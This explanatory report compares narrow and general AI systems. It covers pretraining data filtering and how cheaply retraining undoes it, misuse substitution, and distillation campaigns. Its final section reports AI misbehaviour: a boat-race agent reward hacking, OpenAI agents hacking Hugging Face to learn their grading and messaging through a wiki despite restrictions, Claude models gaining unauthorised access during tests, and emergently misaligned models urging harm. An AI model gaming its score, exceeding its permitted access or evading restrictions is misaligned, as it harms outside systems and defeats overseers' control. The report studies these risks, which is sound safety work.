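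Approval based on large trials is also slow. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. The result was still useful because radiologists were reading mammograms in much the same way, although ScreenPoint had updated its software. A general model would have gone through several generations by then, and people would probably have found many new uses for it.

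### Why narrow systems worked for these tasks

Probably the most important feature these successful systems share is that people can eventually learn the right answer without trusting the model. Biopsies and cancer registers show what a mammogram reader missed, the next day's temperature shows whether a forecast was right, and a simulated flight shows whether two aircraft came too close. Developers can use these answers to train a system and to find out when it stops working.

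These systems also had plenty of data about their tasks. Transpara's developers had hundreds of thousands of mammograms, weather models can learn from more than 40 years of global weather, and the collision-avoidance networks learned from a computer-calculated table. Data on a single subject was enough because there was so much of it, so these cases support leaving out other subjects but not training on fewer examples.

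How people used the systems also mattered. Radiologists could overrule Transpara, and forecasters still have the physics-based model. The sepsis model did badly despite having fixed inputs and outputs and plenty of hospital records, so a bounded task and ample data aren't enough. Its users also needed to check it regularly against outcomes in their own hospital.

Much high-stakes work lacks these features. When a doctor decides whether a frail patient can safely go home, there may be no later test of whether the decision was right. If the patient falls a week later, the decision may still have been the best one available.

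## Whether leaving dangerous subjects out of training prevents misuse

Leaving dangerous subjects out of a language model's training data makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. The model becomes bad at those subjects, usually with little harm to its other abilities, and the missing abilities are harder to restore than ones that developers suppress after training. But restoring them can still take little effort, and a model that never learned a subject can often use a text about it in the prompt.

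### Removing whole documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats to see whether open-weight models could then withstand retraining. Several hundred steps of retraining or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards. (In each step, the model adjusts its parameters after processing one batch of text.) The filter had two stages:

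1. **Keywords.** A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This was quick, and about 92% of the documents passed without any further check.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and judged whether each was really about the target subject. A harmless document that happened to mention pathogens could therefore stay.

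The stronger version of the filter removed every document the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weaker version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, even with the classifier.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never showed the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on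 it. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or academic subjects other than biology.

The researchers then retrained the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted learning it for the whole test, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly weakened those added safeguards, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore remove an added safeguard by accident.

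O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to get, and mention that the WMDP materials cost over $200,000 to make. That sum includes the test questions, so the text alone would have cost less.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

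The filtered models could still use information they had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did prevent models from using dangerous text supplied in a prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking worked best together, but no combination the researchers tested withstood retraining and supplied text at the same time.

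O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document could read it without the model's help. This is reassuring if the document contains a simple answer, but a capable model could still help a person who can't understand the document by explaining it or combining it with other documents.

The same weakness can be useful when a model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer could give trusted users a database on the missing subject and withhold it from everyone else. A hospital's poison specialists, for example, could have access to toxicology papers that the public version of the model can't retrieve.

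The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology text helped them guess the answers.

### Removing single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text and misses dangerous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford measured this for medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Only about 23% of the educational web pages in their data contained no medical tokens at all. Among the pages that a classifier labelled as medical, only half the tokens were. They therefore labelled individual tokens and tried two ways of filtering them:

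- **Loss masking.** The model reads the medical tokens, but it gets no training in predicting them.
- **Removal.** A placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

If "insert the catheter" counts as medical in the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter on Monday", a model trained with loss masking reads the whole sentence but learns to predict only the other words. Removal leaves a gap between "will" and "on Monday". Masking keeps the sentence intact, but the model may still learn some medical knowledge from what it reads.

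Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could afford to train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with an unfiltered model, these models did slightly worse in biology and about equally well in other subjects.

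The filtered models also gave much worse answers to ordinary health questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, evidently without detecting that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Removing medical tokens slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000. To calculate this, Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text, on medical papers:

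slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss)

The filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Developers who want the best result from a given amount of computation usually increase both in proportion, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have 1/84 of the filtered model's 1.8 billion parameters, or about 22 million, and 1/84 of its training text.

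By the same calculation, filtering whole documents, which gave a slowdown of about 30, made the model comparable to one with about 330 million parameters. Token filtering was clearly more effective, but the exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because the calculation seems to extend the trend for unfiltered models well below 61 million parameters, the size of the smallest model in the main experiments.

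The 7,000-fold figure also doesn't measure how much more computation an attacker would need, because an attacker starts with a finished model that already knows English and biology and only has to add medical knowledge. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had "unlearned" medicine after training. The model trained with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

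### Teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer

A developer would want a model trained without a dangerous subject to decline questions about it instead of inventing answers. Research on toxic language had given reason to doubt that this would work, since models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were sometimes worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

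The researchers think the task was easy for the token-filtered models because they only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it often consists of ordinary words. Consistent with this explanation, small token-filtered models were much worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology text from infectious disease text. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse only some.

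### One training run for several groups of users

Modular pretraining, or GRAM, avoids separate training runs by giving each sensitive subject a module that the developer can switch off. In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, a model with 800 million parameters learned from each batch of text as follows:

| Text in the batch | Core | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| General | Always learns | One random module also learns, 20% of the time |
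| Virology | Learns half the time | The virology module always learns, and the others are off |

The core processes every batch, including those it doesn't learn from. Letting it learn from more of the virology text would make the full model better at virology, but would also leave more virology knowledge in the core after the developer switched the module off. Turning on a random module for some of the general text trains the core to work well with or without a module.

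Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each subject throughout training. For any other model and subject, they then calculate:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needs to reach the other model's loss) / (steps it needs to reach its own final loss)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps. If a model with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 40,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.4. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for subjects the user is allowed to access and 0 for the rest. In practice it stays well above 0, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which the model can still predict. In a test with children's stories, the ratio for one missing type of story was 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with GRAM.

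One can't convert between this measure and Rathi and Radford's slowdown, although one looks like the inverse of the other. Rathi and Radford compared separate models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues followed one model's progress.

The four sensitive subjects in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. The researchers compared five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. Filtering required a separate training run for each version. GRAM gave nearly the same results from a single run, using a fifth of the training compute.

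A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in this comparison. The researchers trained a general model, then trained a small add-on for each subject while leaving the general model unchanged. But GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together, because the add-ons interfered with one another.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained without a subject fell further behind the ordinary model on it, while their general performance stayed close. The researchers suggest that small models learn mostly general language, which helps with every subject, while larger ones also learn specialist facts that other text doesn't teach. If so, filtering should become more effective in larger models, at least when the filter catches nearly all the relevant text.

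### Text that the filter misses

Filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. If those rates held for a collection of 100 million documents and the filter flagged 8.42% of them, the developer would lose about 4.7 million harmless documents and keep about 76,000 relevant ones.

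Those 76,000 documents could matter a lot. When Rathi and Radford deliberately changed some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks at all suspicious, but then the model also loses useful knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues try to make such mistakes less harmful by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject can change only the reserved part, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled text can change any part. In one test, they trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and leaving 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens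 of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

This works because the reserved part becomes good at Spanish early in training, so unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part as well. But when the researchers used the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model's general performance fell as much as it would have with about 5% less training.

GRAM has the same advantage over filtering. With half the labels missing, the average compute ratio for the unwanted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. For developers with unreliable labels, this advantage is probably a better reason to use modules than the computation they save.

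### Training against the unwanted subject

Besides filtering a subject out of the training text, a developer can train a model to be bad at it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical fifth of their training text. Then, after every 50 steps of normal training, they ran one step in reverse on some of the most medical documents, so that the model became worse at predicting them.

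They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. With 1 billion parameters, a model that had gone through this suppression needed about 20 times as many tokens as one with document filtering alone. Its general performance hardly changed, although it did somewhat worse in biology. The benefit grew quickly with size, from about 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. But the suppressed 1-billion-parameter model still caught up after only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number in its original training.

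### What it costs to restore a subject

The studies give very different estimates of tamper resistance:

| Model | Safeguard | Missing subject | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters | Document filtering | Biology related to threats | Still resistant after 305 million |
| 254 million parameters | Document filtering | Biology | 85 million |
| 254 million parameters | Deleting a reserved part | Biology | 92 million |
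| 1 billion parameters | Document filtering | Medicine | 0.10 million |
| 1 billion parameters | Token filtering | Medicine | 0.23 million |
| 1 billion parameters | Document filtering and suppression | Medicine | 2.09 million |

Much of the variation probably comes from the tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their models could answer questions, while the others measured how well models predicted text. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on web pages but retrained and tested them on medical papers. A model could improve quickly on that test by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia articles throughout, so their models had no new style to learn. Restoring biology took 85 million tokens, more than half the number they had filtered out (about 137 million).

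The higher estimates may therefore be closer to the cost of restoring real knowledge, but they are still small compared with the cost of training a capable model from scratch. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of restoring missing knowledge of viral proteins at about $80 of computing time.

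Such estimates affect what developers release. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's parameters. That justification is weak if an attacker can get suitable text and restore the missing knowledge at low cost. Filtering is more useful for a model the developer keeps private, because outsiders can't freely retrain it and the developer can add other safeguards.

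### Stand-in subjects and small models

None of these experiments measured whether filtering stops someone from causing harm. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, but making a weapon would also take planning and laboratory skill. The other studies removed subjects such as medicine, Spanish or general biology, which are easier to label than dangerous knowledge scattered across many fields.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit a model's hacking skills without also limiting the skills needed to protect computer networks. Another open question is whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless text. A model that understands chemistry and biology well enough might work out some of what the filter removed, and a more capable model would be better at this.

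The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Filtering worked better on the larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter missed, or from a few supplied in the prompt.

Some evidence comes from larger models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with already trained mixture-of-experts models, including a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They added new experts, trained the model to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then removed those experts. This lowered the Qwen model's score on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 percentage points and changed its score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points.

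After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary text, the model's WMDP-Bio score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best of the older unlearning methods, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, Jin and colleagues left the removable experts in place during that training and cut them out again afterwards. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep improving a model, but it doesn't show how well the published version would resist retraining by someone else.

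Filtering also seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as going along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) likewise found that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. A filtered model might therefore be less able to help an attacker but just as willing.

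### General models with a gap

Every filtered language model in these experiments was still general, so the results support filtering the training data of general models more directly than they support training narrow ones.

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removed medicine, chemistry and earth science as well as biology. The resulting model knew less biology, but restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens instead of 85 million, only about 8% more. The model also did worse on the related subjects. If larger models behave the same way, leaving out neighbouring subjects adds little protection against retraining and removes a good deal of useful knowledge.

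An attacker who wanted advice on virology would gain almost nothing by starting from a mammogram reader, because it has no language at all. A language model trained only on hospital pharmacy falls somewhere between a mammogram reader and a filtered general model. Its training would cover far less than the filtered model's, but would still include English and a good deal of chemistry. Nobody seems to have measured how much training it would take to teach such a model a dangerous subject.

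## Hazardous narrow models and the general models that remain available

Some narrow models, unlike those that read mammograms, work on subjects that are dangerous in themselves. Even when a narrow model is harmless, a hospital that adopts it does not stop attackers from using general models elsewhere.

### Narrow models for dangerous subjects

In 2022, Fabio Urbina, who worked at a drug-discovery company, and his colleagues reported that software for finding new medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. They didn't make any of the molecules, which would have taken further skill and materials. But the software was narrow by almost any definition, and its developers could hardly have made it safe by narrowing it further, because a tool for finding safe medicines needs some information about toxicity.

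Protein language models raise the same problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by predicting hidden letters. Biologists use them for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will change what a protein does. Although the models can't write English, they could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Maiwald and colleagues point out that specialised biology models are typically open-weight and smaller than leading general models, so they are easier to train, share and modify.

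Developers have mostly responded by filtering the training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

### Protein models that never saw a virus

Maiwald and colleagues tested how well such filtering works by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on every kind of protein, while others were trained without proteins from human-infecting viruses or without any viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral ones.

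At every size, the models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting them, and the gap widened as the models grew. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. In one test, the researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with a ranking from laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the scores by these amounts:

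| Proteins tested | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered model therefore got about 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins and nearly all of it on other proteins. But most of the loss on viral proteins came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so there was more performance to lose there.

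The protection was cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins brought the largest model up to the level of the unfiltered one for $47 to $79 of computing, using less than half a percent as many tokens as the original training. Restoring the 650-million-parameter model cost roughly $15 at the same prices. The cost rose with size because larger models had a bigger gap to close. Filtering might therefore give much larger models real protection, but part of the appeal of narrow models is that they are small.

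A filtered model can regain part of an ability without training on the subject its developer filtered out. After fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead.

These tests measured predictions about viral proteins, not how much a model would help someone cause harm. The researchers trained each model only once, and the design they used, ESM-2, is relatively poor at viral proteins. Their cost estimates exclude the work of finding suitable data, though most of that data is public.

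Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling data shows some promise because removing one group of viruses from the data mostly affected predictions about that group, and data on the other viruses did not make up for the loss. Restricting new data about the most dangerous pathogens might therefore help, although it can't withdraw what is already public.

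Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar case for controlling access to general models. The company found people using its Claude models to study new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. It couldn't reliably tell users' intentions from their technical questions, and concluded that only trusted users should have access to the models' most advanced biological capabilities.

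### Hijacking a system or choosing one

An attacker can hijack a system that an organisation already uses, or choose any available model. Narrow systems offer some protection against hijacking. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a victim's API key, a code that lets software use an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If the service had only scored mammograms, the key would not have helped them carry out these attacks.

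A hijacker can still turn a narrow system against its own users, for example by making a mammogram reader miss cancers. The stolen key let these criminals work at someone else's expense and under someone else's name, but without it they would probably have used another model that could do the same work.

Attackers who can choose freely often combine models from several companies. Anthropic describes a China-based studio whose dating apps passed off AI personas as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a small model from another provider suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model made the pictures. A hospital's choice of software would not have affected this scheme.

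### How much misuse a replacement prevents

The effect of replacing a system depends on how many attackers preferred it and how good their alternatives are:

reduction in misuse = s × (1 − r)

s is the share of attackers for whom the replaced system was the best option, and r is the share of the harm they could still do with their next-best option. The formula assumes all attackers would do equal harm. If they wouldn't, s is instead the share of total harm that the attackers counted in s would do with the replaced system.

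Suppose 1,000 people around the world want AI help to break into computer networks. For 990 of them, the best option is a public model. The other 10 have hijacked a hospital's general assistant. If the hospital replaces it with narrow tools, those 10 switch to a public model and can do 90% as much harm as before. The total harm the 1,000 people can do falls by 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Among people trying to steal that hospital's patient records, the assistant would be the best option for 80% because it can open the records. Without it, they would have to break in some other way and could do only 25% as much harm. The harm from this group would therefore fall by 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

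These numbers are invented, but they show how one replacement could protect a hospital well and barely affect misuse worldwide. The hospital might get much of the same protection by keeping the general assistant and cutting off its access to the records.

Persuading more hospitals to switch would raise s, but the reduction in harm cannot exceed 1 − r. If attackers' next-best option is 90% as useful (r = 0.9), replacing every system they preferred would prevent only 10% of the harm. The quality of the remaining models therefore matters more than the number of organisations that switch.

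### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to take away, because their developers can't recall copies or monitor their use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares them on hacking tasks with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. It reports that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

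GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, and a full attempt cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Safeguards did little to impede the tests of open-weight models.

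Estimates of the lag depend on the ability and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several by that research group, and *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
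| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. General scores can also be poor predictors of a particular dangerous ability. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored close to the best closed models on popular tests but far below them on a British test of hacking.

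A lag of about half a year gives defenders some time to prepare, especially after a sudden advance. In April 2026, two closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. For attackers who can wait a few months, r is probably close to 1.

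### Unauthorised distillation

Companies can also copy some of a competing model's abilities by secretly collecting its answers and training their own model on them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

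OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes an attempt, first seen in July, to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence. In a joint advisory, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), go further, naming six Chinese companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy.

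The newsletter Interconnects argues that Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to have contributed more than a little. The Decoder suggests that the model's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. The number of exchanges can't settle this because it doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. The accusers also have commercial or political reasons to emphasise copying.

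It hardly matters to a hospital whether attackers' alternative models came from copying or independent research. It matters more for policy, because restricting access to the best models would slow the spread of alternatives only if copying is important. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public.

Distillation may also weaken the case for leaving dangerous subjects out of training data. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. It also says that its safeguards don't transfer to the new model. Anthropic doesn't describe these experiments in detail. If the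 finding also holds for small specialist models, developers who distil them from general models can't judge their abilities only by the subjects of the training examples.

### Whether adoption could shrink the supply

Supporters of narrow models could reply that the calculation treats the supply of general models as fixed. If hospitals, banks and power companies all bought narrow tools, developers of general models would earn less and might train fewer of them. Attackers' alternatives would then improve more slowly, so r would be lower than if everyone kept buying general systems.

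The argument is reasonable, but the effect could be small. Suppose high-stakes users provide 10% of a developer's revenue and half of that business moves to narrow tools. Revenue falls by 5%. If it otherwise keeps doubling every year, the developer reaches any later level of revenue less than a month later than it would have.

Judging the reply would require knowing how much of developers' revenue comes from high-stakes users, whether developers who lose those customers cut training or find others, and whether the companies that publish open-weight models depend on this revenue at all. The reply would be weaker if buyers prefer systems that can do more, as Gwern expects. It would also be weaker if narrow tools are made by pruning or distilling general models, because demand for those tools would give developers another reason to train the general ones.

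The best evidence would come from a large switch, such as a national health service replacing its general assistants with narrow models. Researchers could compare training budgets at the developers that lost the business with budgets at similar developers that didn't, and check whether total spending fell or just moved between companies. Even a clear fall would affect only future models, since people would still have copies of the open-weight models already released.

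## Whether narrow training makes misalignment less likely or less harmful

A misaligned system can do harm without any attacker. Narrow training probably limits that harm if the model really lacks broad abilities, but there is little evidence that it makes misalignment less likely. Narrow agents have often learned to pursue the wrong goal. A supposedly narrow model fine-tuned or distilled from a general one can also pick up unwanted behaviour unrelated to its task.

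### The argument from limited capabilities

The argument starts from Michaud and colleagues' observation that a system needs many different skills to operate on its own in the world. To escape people's control, it would have to make multi-step plans, persuade or deceive anyone who could stop it, and navigate computer networks. It would also need to understand its own situation, including that it is an AI system and that people may be testing it. A model that turns mammograms into scores can do none of this. If its scores are wrong, patients suffer, but it can't cover up the errors or copy itself to another computer.

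This is an argument about only one of the two quantities that matter:

expected harm = chance of misalignment × harm if misaligned

Suppose a narrow controller for a factory has a 5% chance of having learned the wrong aim, which would cause €1 million of damage. A general agent in the same job has only a 1% chance of having learned the wrong aim, but that would cause €100 million of damage. The expected harm is €50,000 for the narrow system and €1 million for the general one, so the narrow system is safer even though it is five times as likely to be misaligned. If the general agent would cause only €2 million of damage, its expected harm would be €20,000 and the ranking would reverse.

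Reviews of general models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, give the argument some support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its first claim was that they probably lacked "strong covert capabilities". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own account.

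If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection will weaken as general models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI systems that automate AI research. METR again rates the risk from the July models as low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The next version of a mammogram reader, by contrast, will probably read mammograms better but still be unable to plan. This is an advantage of narrow systems, although METR did not compare them with general ones.

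Local harm can still be serious. A power grid controller could cause a blackout without persuading anyone, and if every screening clinic in a country used the same model, it could miss the same kind of tumour at all of them. The argument that narrow training limits harm mainly rules out catastrophes in which a system acts far beyond its job.

### Narrow agents that learned the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, called the reward. Training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. This can go wrong if the reward doesn't match what the developer wants.

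In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course, not from finishing the race. In an example of what researchers call reward hacking, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

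An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so they had kept their skills but were using them for a different aim. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to collect them. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

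These results suggest that cutting the number of training examples could raise the chance of a wrong aim, even in a system that does only one job. If the coin is always at the end of the level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward, and only levels where the coin is elsewhere can separate them. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. A developer who kept only typical cases would discard those levels, much as a method that keeps easy photographs discards photographs of ducks in forests.

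The agents in all these games could harm nothing outside the game. General agents have made similar errors with wider consequences. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. Like the boat, the agents that hacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score, but they could write code and break into other computers instead of only steering.

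Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". So a general model can pursue a goal as single-mindedly as the boat did, with far more ways of reaching it. The models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their cyber safeguards. Tighter access limits might have contained them without any change to their training. But a general agent that is good at hacking may be able to extend its own access, which a mammogram reader cannot do.

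### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow task can change its behavior far beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity.

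Betley and colleagues also trained control models. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples requested it for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

The effect also appears in small models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even models with only half a billion parameters showed the effect. A hospital that fine-tunes a small language model therefore can't rely on the model's size for protection. However, these researchers filled their datasets with bad advice on purpose, and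 a hospital's data should be mostly sound.

The misalignment rates are less precise than they look because they depend on the questions, the model used as a judge and the cut-off scores. Usually another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cut-off is meant to exclude nonsense.

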